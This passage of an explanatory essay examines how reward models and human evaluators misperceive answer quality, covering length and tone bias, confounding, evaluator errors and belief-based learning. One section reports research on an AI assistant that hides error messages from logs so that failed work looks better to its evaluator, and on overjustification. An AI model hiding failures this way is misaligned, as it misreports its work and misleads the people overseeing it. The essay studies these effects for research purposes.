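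None of the inputs in the reaching task was noisy, so the two-feature formula would predict no weight on the distractors. The reward model may have weighted them because even 52,326 comparisons were too few to rule out the slight correlation. Alternatively, the network may have had the right inputs but combined them badly, making its internal measure of progress towards the target unreliable. A third task, in which the robot had to scratch an itch, makes the second explanation more plausible. Neither more data nor a larger network produced a usable reward, but performance rose sharply once the reward model received an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. The other inputs already contained that information, but the network hadn't learned to extract it.

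### Length and tone in language reward models

A reward model could detect many features of text almost without error. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several of them by counting, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Correctness is much harder to detect. If measurement error explains length bias, the reward models that are worst at recognising correct answers should rely on length the most.

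Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, provide data for this test. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they collected an incorrect answer and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average). They then had a language model lengthen the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

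| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |

The DeBERTa model fits the prediction well. It can't tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and it strongly favours longer ones. Fein and colleagues also estimated the direction in its activations that separates verbose from concise answers. When they removed it, the model's success with verbose answers fell to 46.6%, so its apparent skill with them had come from length.

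The other four models fit less well. They penalise length, and the size of the penalty has no clear relation to how well they recognise correct answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can introduce the opposite bias. With independent errors, the formula gives length a negative weight only if ρ is negative in the training data or evaluators dislike length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that models that score translations gave longer translations lower scores even when their true quality was the same. Measurement error could explain this if longer translations in the training data tended to be worse. Only one of the five models, DeBERTa, fits well, and it is older and has a different architecture, so its fit is fairly weak evidence.

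Tone gives a similarly mixed result. Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers on four benchmarks, and the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Wrong answers are probably hedged more often, so a model that detects correctness poorly could score answers more accurately by penalising hedging. But DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, while the other models' fell by 22.6 to 30.6. The simple account predicts that DeBERTa's would fall the most, unless DeBERTa also detects hedging poorly.

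When several features correlate with accuracy, a reward model retrained without one of them can still use the others, and may give them more weight. Suppose the original example also includes confidence, which has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy and is related to length only through accuracy. Perceived accuracy then gets a weight of 0.474, and length and confidence get 0.211 each. If a developer retrains the reward model without length, the weight on confidence rises to 0.235. The increase is small, but it would be larger if length and confidence were more closely related.

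Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a shift of this kind in a trained policy. They trained a small Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models, with a penalty for each token. Under the largest penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. However, a policy penalized for length may drop its hedges just to save words, so the experiment shows that length and confidence are linked, but not that the reward model misreads accuracy.

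### Misreading, taste or confounding?

Length bias has at least two other explanations. Evaluators may like long answers for their own sake, in which case β2 is above zero and the reward model has learned their preference correctly. Or the training data may be confounded, meaning that something else affects both the length of the answers and the evaluators' choices.

Scores and perceived features alone aren't enough to tell misreading from taste. For example, a learner that reads accuracy with a reliability of 0.6, when accuracy is worth 1 and length 0, learns the same weights as one that reads accuracy perfectly when accuracy is worth 0.529 and length 0.235. Lamparth and colleagues make the more general point that many reward functions can explain the same preference comparisons, and that a larger sample does not settle which one is right.

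Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which preference data do reveal what evaluators value. They treat a prompt and two answers as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the evaluator's choice as the outcome. Three of their conditions matter most here:

- **Unconfoundedness:** no hidden trait of the evaluators affects both the texts they see and the choices they make.
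- **Latent positivity:** every combination of the underlying features has some chance of appearing in the data.
- **Latent sufficiency:** the features include everything about the texts that affects the reward.

The first condition often fails when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and both receive and prefer complex answers full of jargon. A reward model could wrongly predict that everyone likes such answers.

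One experiment tested confounding with 30,000 comparisons, labelled for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often the type of prompt matched the evaluator's goal. When prompt type and goal were unrelated in training, the simplest reward model predicted 60.0% of choices correctly on mismatched prompts. When they always matched in training, it predicted 54.9%. Two more elaborate designs did better under moderate confounding, but they also fell below 55% when the match was perfect. Confounding can therefore make a reward model less accurate even when the model is given each evaluator's goal, as it was here.

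A second experiment varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following. The labels came from a known formula that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following 3/4, but the reward model received only the text. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so this is a realistic concern.

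Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the decline to a shortage of informative pairs, which enough data could in principle overcome. Measurement error would cause a similar decline because contamination grows with ρ, but in that case extra comparisons would help only if they made the reward model measure the features more accurately. Every training set in the experiment had 15,000 pairs, so the results fit both explanations. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many pairs, while keeping the part of the network that measures the features fixed, would help distinguish between them.

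Looking inside the reward model is a less reliable test. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured how much each internal component of two reward models contributed to the score, then swapped each component's activity between preferred and rejected answers to see how much the score changed. The rank correlations between the two measures were −0.256 and −0.027. A large contribution from a component that tracks length would therefore be weak evidence that length causes the high score.

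Changing the answers, the inputs or the way evaluators receive prompts is more informative. The next table gives the result that each explanation predicts when no other explanation applies. Here, confounding means that people who like long answers also write prompts that produce them.

| Test | Misread accuracy | Taste for length | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators compare two answers they know to be accurate and that differ only in length | No preference | Longer answer preferred | Preference varies between evaluators |
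| The reward model receives a reliable check of accuracy | Weight on length falls | No change | No change |
| Evaluators receive prompts at random | No change | No change | Weight on length changes |

In the second test, if the check raises the reliability of perceived accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, the weight on length should fall from 0.235 to 0.065. Any part of the original weight that came from taste should remain.

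Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs that differ in a single feature and asking evaluators to give reasons for their choices. Both would help, but such pairs are hard to make. For example, Fein and colleagues lengthened answers by prompting for more explanation and additional context, so an evaluator who preferred the longer version might be rewarding the explanation rather than its length. Asking for a reason could reveal this if the evaluator gives a more specific answer than "it was more thorough".

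## Does it matter who misperceives, the evaluator or the reward model?

So far, the reward model has misread answers whose scores were correct. In practice, evaluators assign the scores, and they can misread answers too. If the evaluator makes the same errors instead of the reward model, the learned values change, and a penalty for fluent answers can become a bonus.

### The same errors in three places

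If only the reward model makes the errors in the running example, it learns the same values as before, 0.923 and 0.364, and the gap between them, 0.559, depends on how common accurate answers are.

Now suppose that the reward model perceives every answer correctly, but the evaluator makes the errors and gives a label of 1 to every answer that seems accurate and 0 to every other answer. Of the 800 accurate answers, 720 get a 1, so their average label is 0.9. Of the 200 inaccurate answers, 60 get a 1, so their average is 0.3. The reward model learns these averages:

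learned value of an accurate answer = sensitivity

learned value of an inaccurate answer = 1 − specificity

gap = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = J

When the evaluator misreads, the gap is 0.6 whatever the base rate of accurate answers, because the confusion matrix gives the average labels directly. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were accurate, the evaluator would approve 18 of them and 294 of the other 980, so the average labels would still be 0.9 and 0.3. If the reward model misread instead, the same change would shrink the gap to 0.055.

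The same holds for comparisons. Suppose the evaluator picks an answer that seems accurate over one that seems inaccurate 90% of the time, and chooses at random when both seem accurate or both seem inaccurate. Given one accurate and one inaccurate answer, the evaluator perceives both correctly 63% of the time, mistakes each for the other 3% of the time, and puts them in the same category 34% of the time. The evaluator therefore picks the accurate answer 74% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.05, or 48% of the true difference of 2.2.

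Finally, the evaluator and the reward model may misread exactly the same answers. Every answer that the reward model perceives as accurate then has a label of 1, and every other answer has a label of 0. The learned values are 1 and 0, as they would be with perfect perception.

The next table compares the three cases. The fourth column gives the average extra reward for turning an inaccurate answer into an accurate one. In the last two columns, a reward above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "accurate".

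| Who misreads | Learned values | Gap | Extra reward for accuracy | Agreement with new labels | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 0.923 and 0.364 | 0.559 | 0.336 | 86% | 86% |
| Evaluator only | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 86% | 100% |
| Both, on the same answers | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 100% | 86% |

Developers usually test a reward model on labels held out from training. In this example, a reward model that perceives every answer correctly gets the same score as one that misperceives 14% of them, while one that has copied the evaluator's mistakes gets a perfect score. A developer who relied on this test alone would choose the model that copied the mistakes over the one that perceives every answer correctly.

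If the evaluator and the reward model made errors independently, they would agree on only 77% of answers. High agreement therefore means that both are usually right or that they make the same mistakes, and telling which requires labels from a source with different errors. Shared errors seem most likely when a reward model learns its perceptions from a judge, as the concept bottleneck model described earlier did.

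### Rewarding the appearance that misled the evaluator

Errors usually have a cause, and the reward model's input may include it. Suppose half of the accurate answers and half of the inaccurate ones are fluent, and fluency makes an answer seem accurate. The evaluator approves 380 of the 400 fluent accurate answers and 340 of the 400 plain accurate ones. As in the earlier example of differential error, the evaluator also approves 50 of the 100 fluent inaccurate answers and 10 of the 100 plain inaccurate ones. The overall sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9 and 0.7.

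| Answer | True value | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fluent | 1 | 0.95 |
| Accurate and plain | 1 | 0.85 |
| Inaccurate and fluent | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate and plain | 0 | 0.10 |

A reward model that perceives both accuracy and fluency perfectly will learn the values in the last column. It will give an inaccurate answer 0.4 more reward if the answer is fluent, even though the evaluator doesn't value fluency and fluency is uncorrelated with accuracy in these data. Better perception by the reward model won't remove this extra reward, because the model is already predicting the labels correctly.

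The result is the opposite if the labels are correct and fluency misleads the reward model instead. Of the answers it perceives as accurate, 88% of the fluent ones and 97% of the plain ones are accurate. Of the answers it perceives as inaccurate, 29% of the fluent ones and 40% of the plain ones are accurate. The reward model therefore learns to give fluent answers lower rewards, which compensates for its misperception.

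If the evaluator and the reward model make the same mistakes, the reward model gives fluency no separate weight, because the perceived category already predicts every label. Someone auditing the reward model's weights would find nothing wrong, yet a fluent inaccurate answer would still receive the full reward half of the time.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

An evaluator can also go wrong because some of the evidence is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an AI assistant that works in a computer terminal while the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant's work is a sequence of states, and its true worth is the sum of their rewards. Several sequences can produce the same log, so the evaluator's belief assigns each one a probability. The log's perceived worth is the average true worth of the possible sequences, weighted by these probabilities.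 The evaluator chooses between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with perceived worth as the score.

Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If each sequence always produces the same log, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will learn the perceived worth of each sequence, up to a constant. The policy that earns the highest reward is then the one whose logs look best to the evaluator.

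Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence. Overestimation is the amount by which perceived worth exceeds true worth, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the error goes the other way. Averaged over everything a policy does, they satisfy a simple identity:

perceived worth = true worth + overestimation − underestimation

Two kinds of bad behaviour follow, both defined relative to a reference policy and neither requiring intent. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its perceived worth are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its true worth are both lower, so it gives up real value to look better. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time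 to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal for perceived worth but not for true worth with one that is optimal for true worth but not for perceived worth. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. It has higher perceived worth and lower true worth, so by the identity, its overestimation minus its underestimation must be higher. This requires higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both. Higher overestimation meets the definition of deceptive inflation here, and lower underestimation meets that of overjustification.

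In one of their examples, the assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on it. The driver is worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more. The log of a hidden failure looks the same as the log of an assistant that stopped after the driver, so an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA has to guess which happened. The table gives the average worth of each plan under two sets of assumptions. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

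| Plan after installing the driver | True worth (50% success) | Perceived worth (suspicion 0.5) | True worth (10% success) | Perceived worth (suspicion 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the best plan is to try and log any errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator. Hiding them raises average overestimation from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. When the chance is only 10%, the best plan is to stop. But a suspicious evaluator would read the log from stopping as a probable cover-up, so the assistant makes a visible attempt that will probably fail. This lowers average underestimation from 5.4 to 0 and true worth from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated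 evaluator's choices, and the optimal policies for those models behaved as predicted in both settings.

Moderate suspicion does not prevent hiding. A visible failure totals −4, while a log that doesn't mention CUDA has a perceived worth of 1 minus 6 times the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. Hiding therefore looks better to the evaluator unless that probability is above 83%. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always hid its failures would be certain that such a log concealed one, and the plan's perceived worth would fall to its true worth of 3.0. Lang and colleagues show that perceived and true worth always match if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. These conditions are hard to meet while the policy is still changing during training.

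### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A learner given the evaluator's beliefs about what happened in each log could attribute the evaluator's approval to those believed events instead of the actual ones. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where standard training had led to a suboptimal policy. When they built the evaluator's actual beliefs into the learner, it reached the best policy in three of the four. The exception was the 50% setting above, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The value of each kind of success therefore can't be determined from the evaluator's choices, however much data is collected.

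Real evaluators are unlikely to assign probabilities to entire sequences of computer states, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, as in the robot-hand example. In another of their examples, an evaluator reviews code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator values working code at 2 and a security vulnerability at −5. The evaluator reviews four pieces of code. One works but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so the evaluator gives it a score of 2. The other three have no vulnerabilities, and their scores are enough to establish that working code is worth 2.

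If the learner assumes the evaluator noticed everything, it will conclude that vulnerabilities are worth 0, because the vulnerable code scored the same as safe code would. A learner that knows what the evaluator believed will instead conclude that it has no evidence about vulnerabilities, since the feedback is consistent with any value for them, even a positive one.

A fifth piece of code also works and has a vulnerability, but the evaluator notices this one and scores the code at −3. The learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can subtract 2 from −3 to get the correct value of −5 for a vulnerability, even though the evaluator still misreads the other vulnerable piece. The learner that assumes perfect perception sees two pieces with identical features and scores of 2 and −3. It fits their average, −0.5, and infers a value of −2.5 for a vulnerability, half the true size, because the evaluator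 noticed only one of the two.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Suppose the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs. Then the feedback determines the true worth of every outcome if each outcome's features are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed in at some point. In practice, evaluators need to recognise a bad feature sometimes, but not every time it occurs.

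Nobody can write down a real evaluator's beliefs in full, so Lang and Forré suggest approximating them with two language models. The first model's internal activations would represent what an outcome contains, and the second's would represent what the evaluator thinks it contains. The second model could be the first with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. Developers would fit the reward to the second model's activations and then apply it to the first's. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal and acknowledge that an instruction may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the outcome internally.

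A simpler version may work when the evaluator's only problem is missing information. The reward model would take only the log as input while it learned from the evaluator's choices, and the full record only later, when it scored the policy. It therefore could not learn to attribute the evaluator's approval to something the evaluator never saw. But it would have to generalize from logs to much fuller records.

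### Do human evaluators mistake confidence for accuracy?

Real evaluators make mistakes like those of the invented evaluator who took fluent answers for accurate ones. The clearest early evidence comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. To estimate the true error rates, they also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers found more. Because the researchers did the expert checking themselves, their marks are not entirely independent of the hypothesis.

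Perceived assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores from a separate group of crowdworkers. This doesn't show which caused the other, because better answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found tentative signs that training on human feedback increases assertiveness. At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of such feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models. This would fit a reward model that had learned to reward the assertive tone that misled its evaluators, but comparing a few different models can't rule out other causes.

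In another test, crowdworkers saw an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet crowdworkers marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions. They seem to have formed a poor overall impression and let it affect their judgment of individual features. Correlated errors like this can reverse the sign of a feature's weight.

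Later experiments suggest that tone can affect the perception of one feature without changing the overall verdict. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of how people assess step-by-step explanations by AI models, reports that a confident tone reduced the log-odds of detecting a reasoning error by 0.49. A person who would otherwise catch half of the errors would catch about 38%. But tone had no measurable effect on whether people agreed with the answer or how much they trusted it. A confident tone might therefore distort a rubric item about sound reasoning more than an overall rating.

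*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.064 between how assertive an answer sounded and how certain the model was internally. This suggests that tone was a poor guide to certainty in the models tested, although the assertiveness scores are an imperfect measure of how assertive the answers sound to readers. The scores came from an automated rater and had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings.

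Explanations can mislead people too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the probability that an answer is incorrect given that the user judged it correct. In the running example, this is 60 out of 780, or 7.7%. In the study, people judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave both the merits and the flaws of the answer. False trust depends on how often the model is right, so comparing it across models or sets of questions would be misleading.

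People's preferences may also differ from what helps them judge correctly. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people assessed claims using AI advice in several rhetorical styles. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that did not improve their accuracy. The style they liked best produced no reliable gain in accuracy, while the one that produced the largest gain was only moderately popular. A reward model trained on these preferences would therefore favour the wrong style for helping people judge claims correctly.

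### Ratings that change with the question

Explaining a rating as misperception means assuming that the evaluator has a view and applies it to the wrong facts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences don't reflect a settled view, and that people often produce them on the spot in response to the wording or context of the question. They found that when the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models, and in 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

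In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved the same prompt and answer. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% of the 44 pairs to people who had no real opinion, 32% to preferences constructed on the spot, 9% to problems such as careless reading, and 2% to a genuine but unsettled view. These percentages describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't imply that most stated preferences reflect no real opinion. They also depend on the researchers' judgment of why each person changed their rating.

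Wording also affected ratings. When two prompts in PluriHarms had the same meaning, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference. It could also be misperception, since someone who did not understand the second request would see no harm in it.

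Averaging over enough people would remove most of the problem if unstable ratings only scattered around each person's real view. But the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm 13 points lower on average, and excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It isn't clear that the remaining raters' verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale itself. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether excluding inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

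People may also fail to notice when a record of their choice is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed the swap 91% of the time, and many justified a choice they had not made. This suggests that asking evaluators to explain their labels is an unreliable way to find mistakes. It doesn't mean that the participants' original choices were arbitrary, because the page showed only one answer.

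Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered the models' accuracy in predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small DeBERTa model and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. This is expected when only the evaluator errs, because random errors shrink the gap between two answers' scores well before they change which answer scores higher. Real evaluators' errors are rarely so random, and a reward model that shared them could appear even less affected.

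### Close calls and hidden differences

An even split between two answers usually suggests that they are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it can also mean that one is much better but evaluators rarely notice why. Xing models a comparison as

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

The true value is what the evaluator would assign after considering all the relevant information. Attention is a multiplier for how much of the difference in true value between two answers affects the choice. The default covers other influences, such as the order or format of the answers. If evaluators with full attention would pick the better answer 90% of the time, the true difference is 2.2. With an attention of 0.1 and no default, they will pick it only 55% of the time, and a standard reward model will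 learn a difference of 0.22.

The evaluator in the running example has an attention of 0.48 under this formula, because comparisons between accurate and inaccurate answers produced a score difference of 1.05 instead of 2.2. If attention is the same for every comparison, all the differences shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. However, the number of labels needed to establish which answer is better grows roughly with the inverse square of attention, so cutting attention to a tenth requires about a hundred times as many labels.

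Uneven attention from evaluators can change how the reward model ranks answers. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators easily notice that B is better than C, but barely notice that A is better than either. The log-odds might be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C. The majority favours the better answer in every pair, but no set of scores can match all three numbers, because 0.1 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C would imply 0.6 for A over C. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives A about 0.27, B 0.33 and C 0, so the reward model ranks B first.

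Mistakes on difficult pairs can also do more damage than mistakes on easy ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward models lost almost all of their useful signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. Pairs with hidden differences would tend to have small score differences, since evaluators' choices make them look close.

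Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two AI models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from chance variation. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, patterns that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding prompts, which may demand more attention. However, combining votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern, and Xing does not claim to have shown that attention is the cause. The effect is small, so single scores describe these votes fairly well. This does not rule out misperception, because evaluators who all overlooked the same flaw could produce votes that fit a single set of scores perfectly.

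## Does it help if the learner keeps track of its own uncertainty?

In the running example, a learner that knows how often each verdict is right can hold a belief, meaning a probability for each true category, instead of treating the judge's verdict as certain. For an answer marked accurate, the belief is 0.923 for accurate and 0.077 for inaccurate. For an answer marked inaccurate, it is 0.364 for accurate and 0.636 for inaccurate. As before, the learner also has an error-free score for each answer, 1 if it is accurate and 0 if not. Whether the beliefs help depends on how the learner uses them, and one natural method gives worse values than ignoring them.

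### Sharing scores or fitting them

That method counts each score toward every category in proportion to the learner's belief that the answer belongs there. An answer marked accurate counts as 0.923 of an accurate answer and 0.077 of an inaccurate one, and a category's value is the weighted average of the scores it receives. The 780 answers marked accurate have an average score of 0.923 and contribute 720 units of weight to "accurate" and 60 to "inaccurate". The other 220 have an average score of 0.364 and contribute 80 units to "accurate" and 140 to "inaccurate".

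value of "accurate" = (720 × 0.923 + 80 × 0.364) / 800 = 0.867

value of "inaccurate" = (60 × 0.923 + 140 × 0.364) / 200 = 0.531

The gap is 0.336 for a learner that tracks its uncertainty, compared with 0.559 for one that trusts the verdicts. Each verdict's average score already mixes scores for accurate and inaccurate answers, and sharing mixes the two averages again.

The alternative is to look for category values that explain the scores when weighted by belief:

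predicted score = belief in accurate × value of accurate + belief in inaccurate × value of inaccurate

Writing A and I for the two values, the running example gives one equation for each verdict:

0.923 × A + 0.077 × I = 0.923

0.364 × A + 0.636 × I = 0.364

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.559 × (A − I) = 0.559, so A − I = 1, and the solution is A = 1 and I = 0. The learner recovers the true values without seeing a true category. The method also works for other values. If accurate answers were worth 3 and inaccurate ones 1, the average scores would be 2.846 and 1.727, and solving the equations with those averages would give 3 and 1.

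For a learner that updates its values after every score, the two methods differ in a single term:

sharing: change in a category's value = step size × belief in the category × (score − the category's value)

fitting: change in a category's value = step size × belief in the category × (score − predicted score)

Under sharing, a score of 1 for an answer marked accurate always raises the value of "inaccurate", because the learner compares the score with that category's value alone. Under fitting, the learner compares the score with a prediction that allows for both possibilities, so the value changes only if the score differs from that prediction.

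Statisticians call this fitting method regression calibration. It replaces a faulty feature with its expected true value, given what was observed, and then runs an ordinary regression. Here the feature is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, so its expected value is the learner's belief that the answer is accurate. The method works because the true feature scatters around a correct belief. This makes the error Berkson instead of classical, and Berkson error doesn't shrink the slope of a straight-line fit.

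Fitting also corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where a judge mistook 40% of excellent items for harmful ones and the learner ranked "harmful" above "ordinary". An item marked harmful has a 0.385 chance of being harmful and a 0.615 chance of being excellent. The other two verdicts are always right, so they fix the values of "ordinary" at 0.5 and "excellent" at 1. Items marked harmful have an average score of 0.615, and the excellent items among them account for all of it, so the value of "harmful" is 0.

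The corrected values don't change the reward for a new answer from the same source. An answer marked accurate still gets 0.923 × 1 + 0.077 × 0 = 0.923. The corrected values help when the share of accurate answers changes. If it fell to 20%, a learner that updated its beliefs would give an answer marked accurate the right reward of 0.429 without any new scores, whereas one that had stored a value for each verdict would have to relearn those values.

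### What the beliefs have to get right

The learner's beliefs have to vary from answer to answer. If it knew only that 80% of answers are accurate, it would have one equation, 0.8 × A + 0.2 × I = 0.8. Setting A to 1 and I to 0 satisfies this equation, but so does setting both to 0.8, or A to 0.75 and I to 1. In general, the learner needs at least as many independent patterns of belief as there are categories.

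If beliefs vary only a little, the solution exists but is imprecise. Fitting divides both the uncorrected gap and its margin of error by 0.559, so with 1,000 answers the 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from about 0.88 to 1.13. If 98% of answers were accurate, fitting would divide them by 0.118, magnifying any chance error more than eightfold.

The learner's beliefs also have to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities must match the actual frequencies. The next table shows the values fitted to the same verdicts and scores under different beliefs.

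| Learner | Belief in "accurate" after each verdict | Value of accurate | Value of inaccurate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of every verdict | 1 and 0 | 0.923 | 0.364 | 0.559 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 and 0.20 | 0.930 | 0.222 | 0.708 |
| Calibrated | 0.923 and 0.364 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Underconfident | 0.80 and 0.50 | 1.296 | −0.569 | 1.865 |
| Assumes half of all answers are accurate | 0.75 and 0.125 | 1.147 | 0.252 | 0.895 |

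Trusting the verdicts is the extreme case of overconfidence, which shrinks the gap, while underconfidence exaggerates it. The learner in the last row knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, but its base rate is wrong, and that alone makes both of its values wrong.

All five learners fit the average scores perfectly because two values can always match two averages, so a good fit is no evidence that the beliefs are right. A judge that gave many different probabilities would allow a partial check, because average scores should rise in a straight line with belief, and a curve would show that something is wrong. But the line would stay straight if the judge exaggerated every probability's distance from the average by the same factor.

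Even calibrated beliefs fail if the score depends on the verdict as well as on the true category. In the earlier example of differential error, the inaccurate answers that fooled the judge were worth more than the other inaccurate answers, and fitting gives values of 1.025 and −0.1. It is more worrying when the scores come from an evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the judge. The scores then match the verdicts exactly, and fitting gives 1.138 and −0.65. The learner corrects for errors that were already in the scores, which nearly doubles the gap between the two values. Keeping track of its own uncertainty therefore helps a learner correct for its own misperceptions but not for the evaluator's.

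Learning from comparisons requires one more adjustment. In the earlier example, a reward model that trusted the verdicts learned a score difference of 0.96 instead of 2.2. Dividing 0.96 by the difference in belief, 0.559, gives 1.72, which is still too small because the Bradley–Terry formula is nonlinear. To recover 2.2, the learner has to average the choice probabilities over the possible pairs of true categories, instead of averaging the scores and then applying the formula.

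### Do people learn from beliefs or from categories?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the same problem in people and animals that learn from rewards while unsure what they are looking at. In *Belief states and categorical-choice biases determine reward-based learning under perceptual uncertainty*, Bruckner, Heekeren and Ostwald asked 52 people to look at two striped patches and report which had the stronger contrast (or, for about half of the participants, the weaker). The participants then chose between a red and a blue pattern, one of which was more likely to earn a point. In some blocks, red earned a point 80% of the time when the left patch had the stronger contrast and 20% of the time when the right patch did, with the odds swapped for blue. In other blocks this rule was reversed, so participants had to learn it again in each of the 12 blocks of 25 trials.

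Participants judged the patches correctly 85.7% of the time and chose the better pattern 78% of the time. When the contrasts were obvious, the figures were 99.5% and 90.4%, so uncertainty about the patches made the rewards harder to learn.

Bruckner and colleagues compared seven models of this behaviour. One chose at random, three used Bayesian inference, and three used Q-learning, which moves a stored value a small step towards each new reward. Within each group of three, one model learned from beliefs, one treated its own judgment of the patches as certain, and one mixed the two. In simulations, only the Bayesian model that used beliefs learned the true figure of 80% accurately. The others tended to underestimate it.

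The Q-learning model that used beliefs took smaller steps when it was unsure, but this caution was not enough because it still compared each reward with the value for the more likely state. Suppose red pays 80% of the time when the left patch is stronger and 20% when the right patch is. If the model is 70% sure that the left patch is stronger, red should pay 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. The Bayesian model expects 62%, but the Q-learning model expects 80%, so on average it receives less than it expects and lowers a value that was correct.

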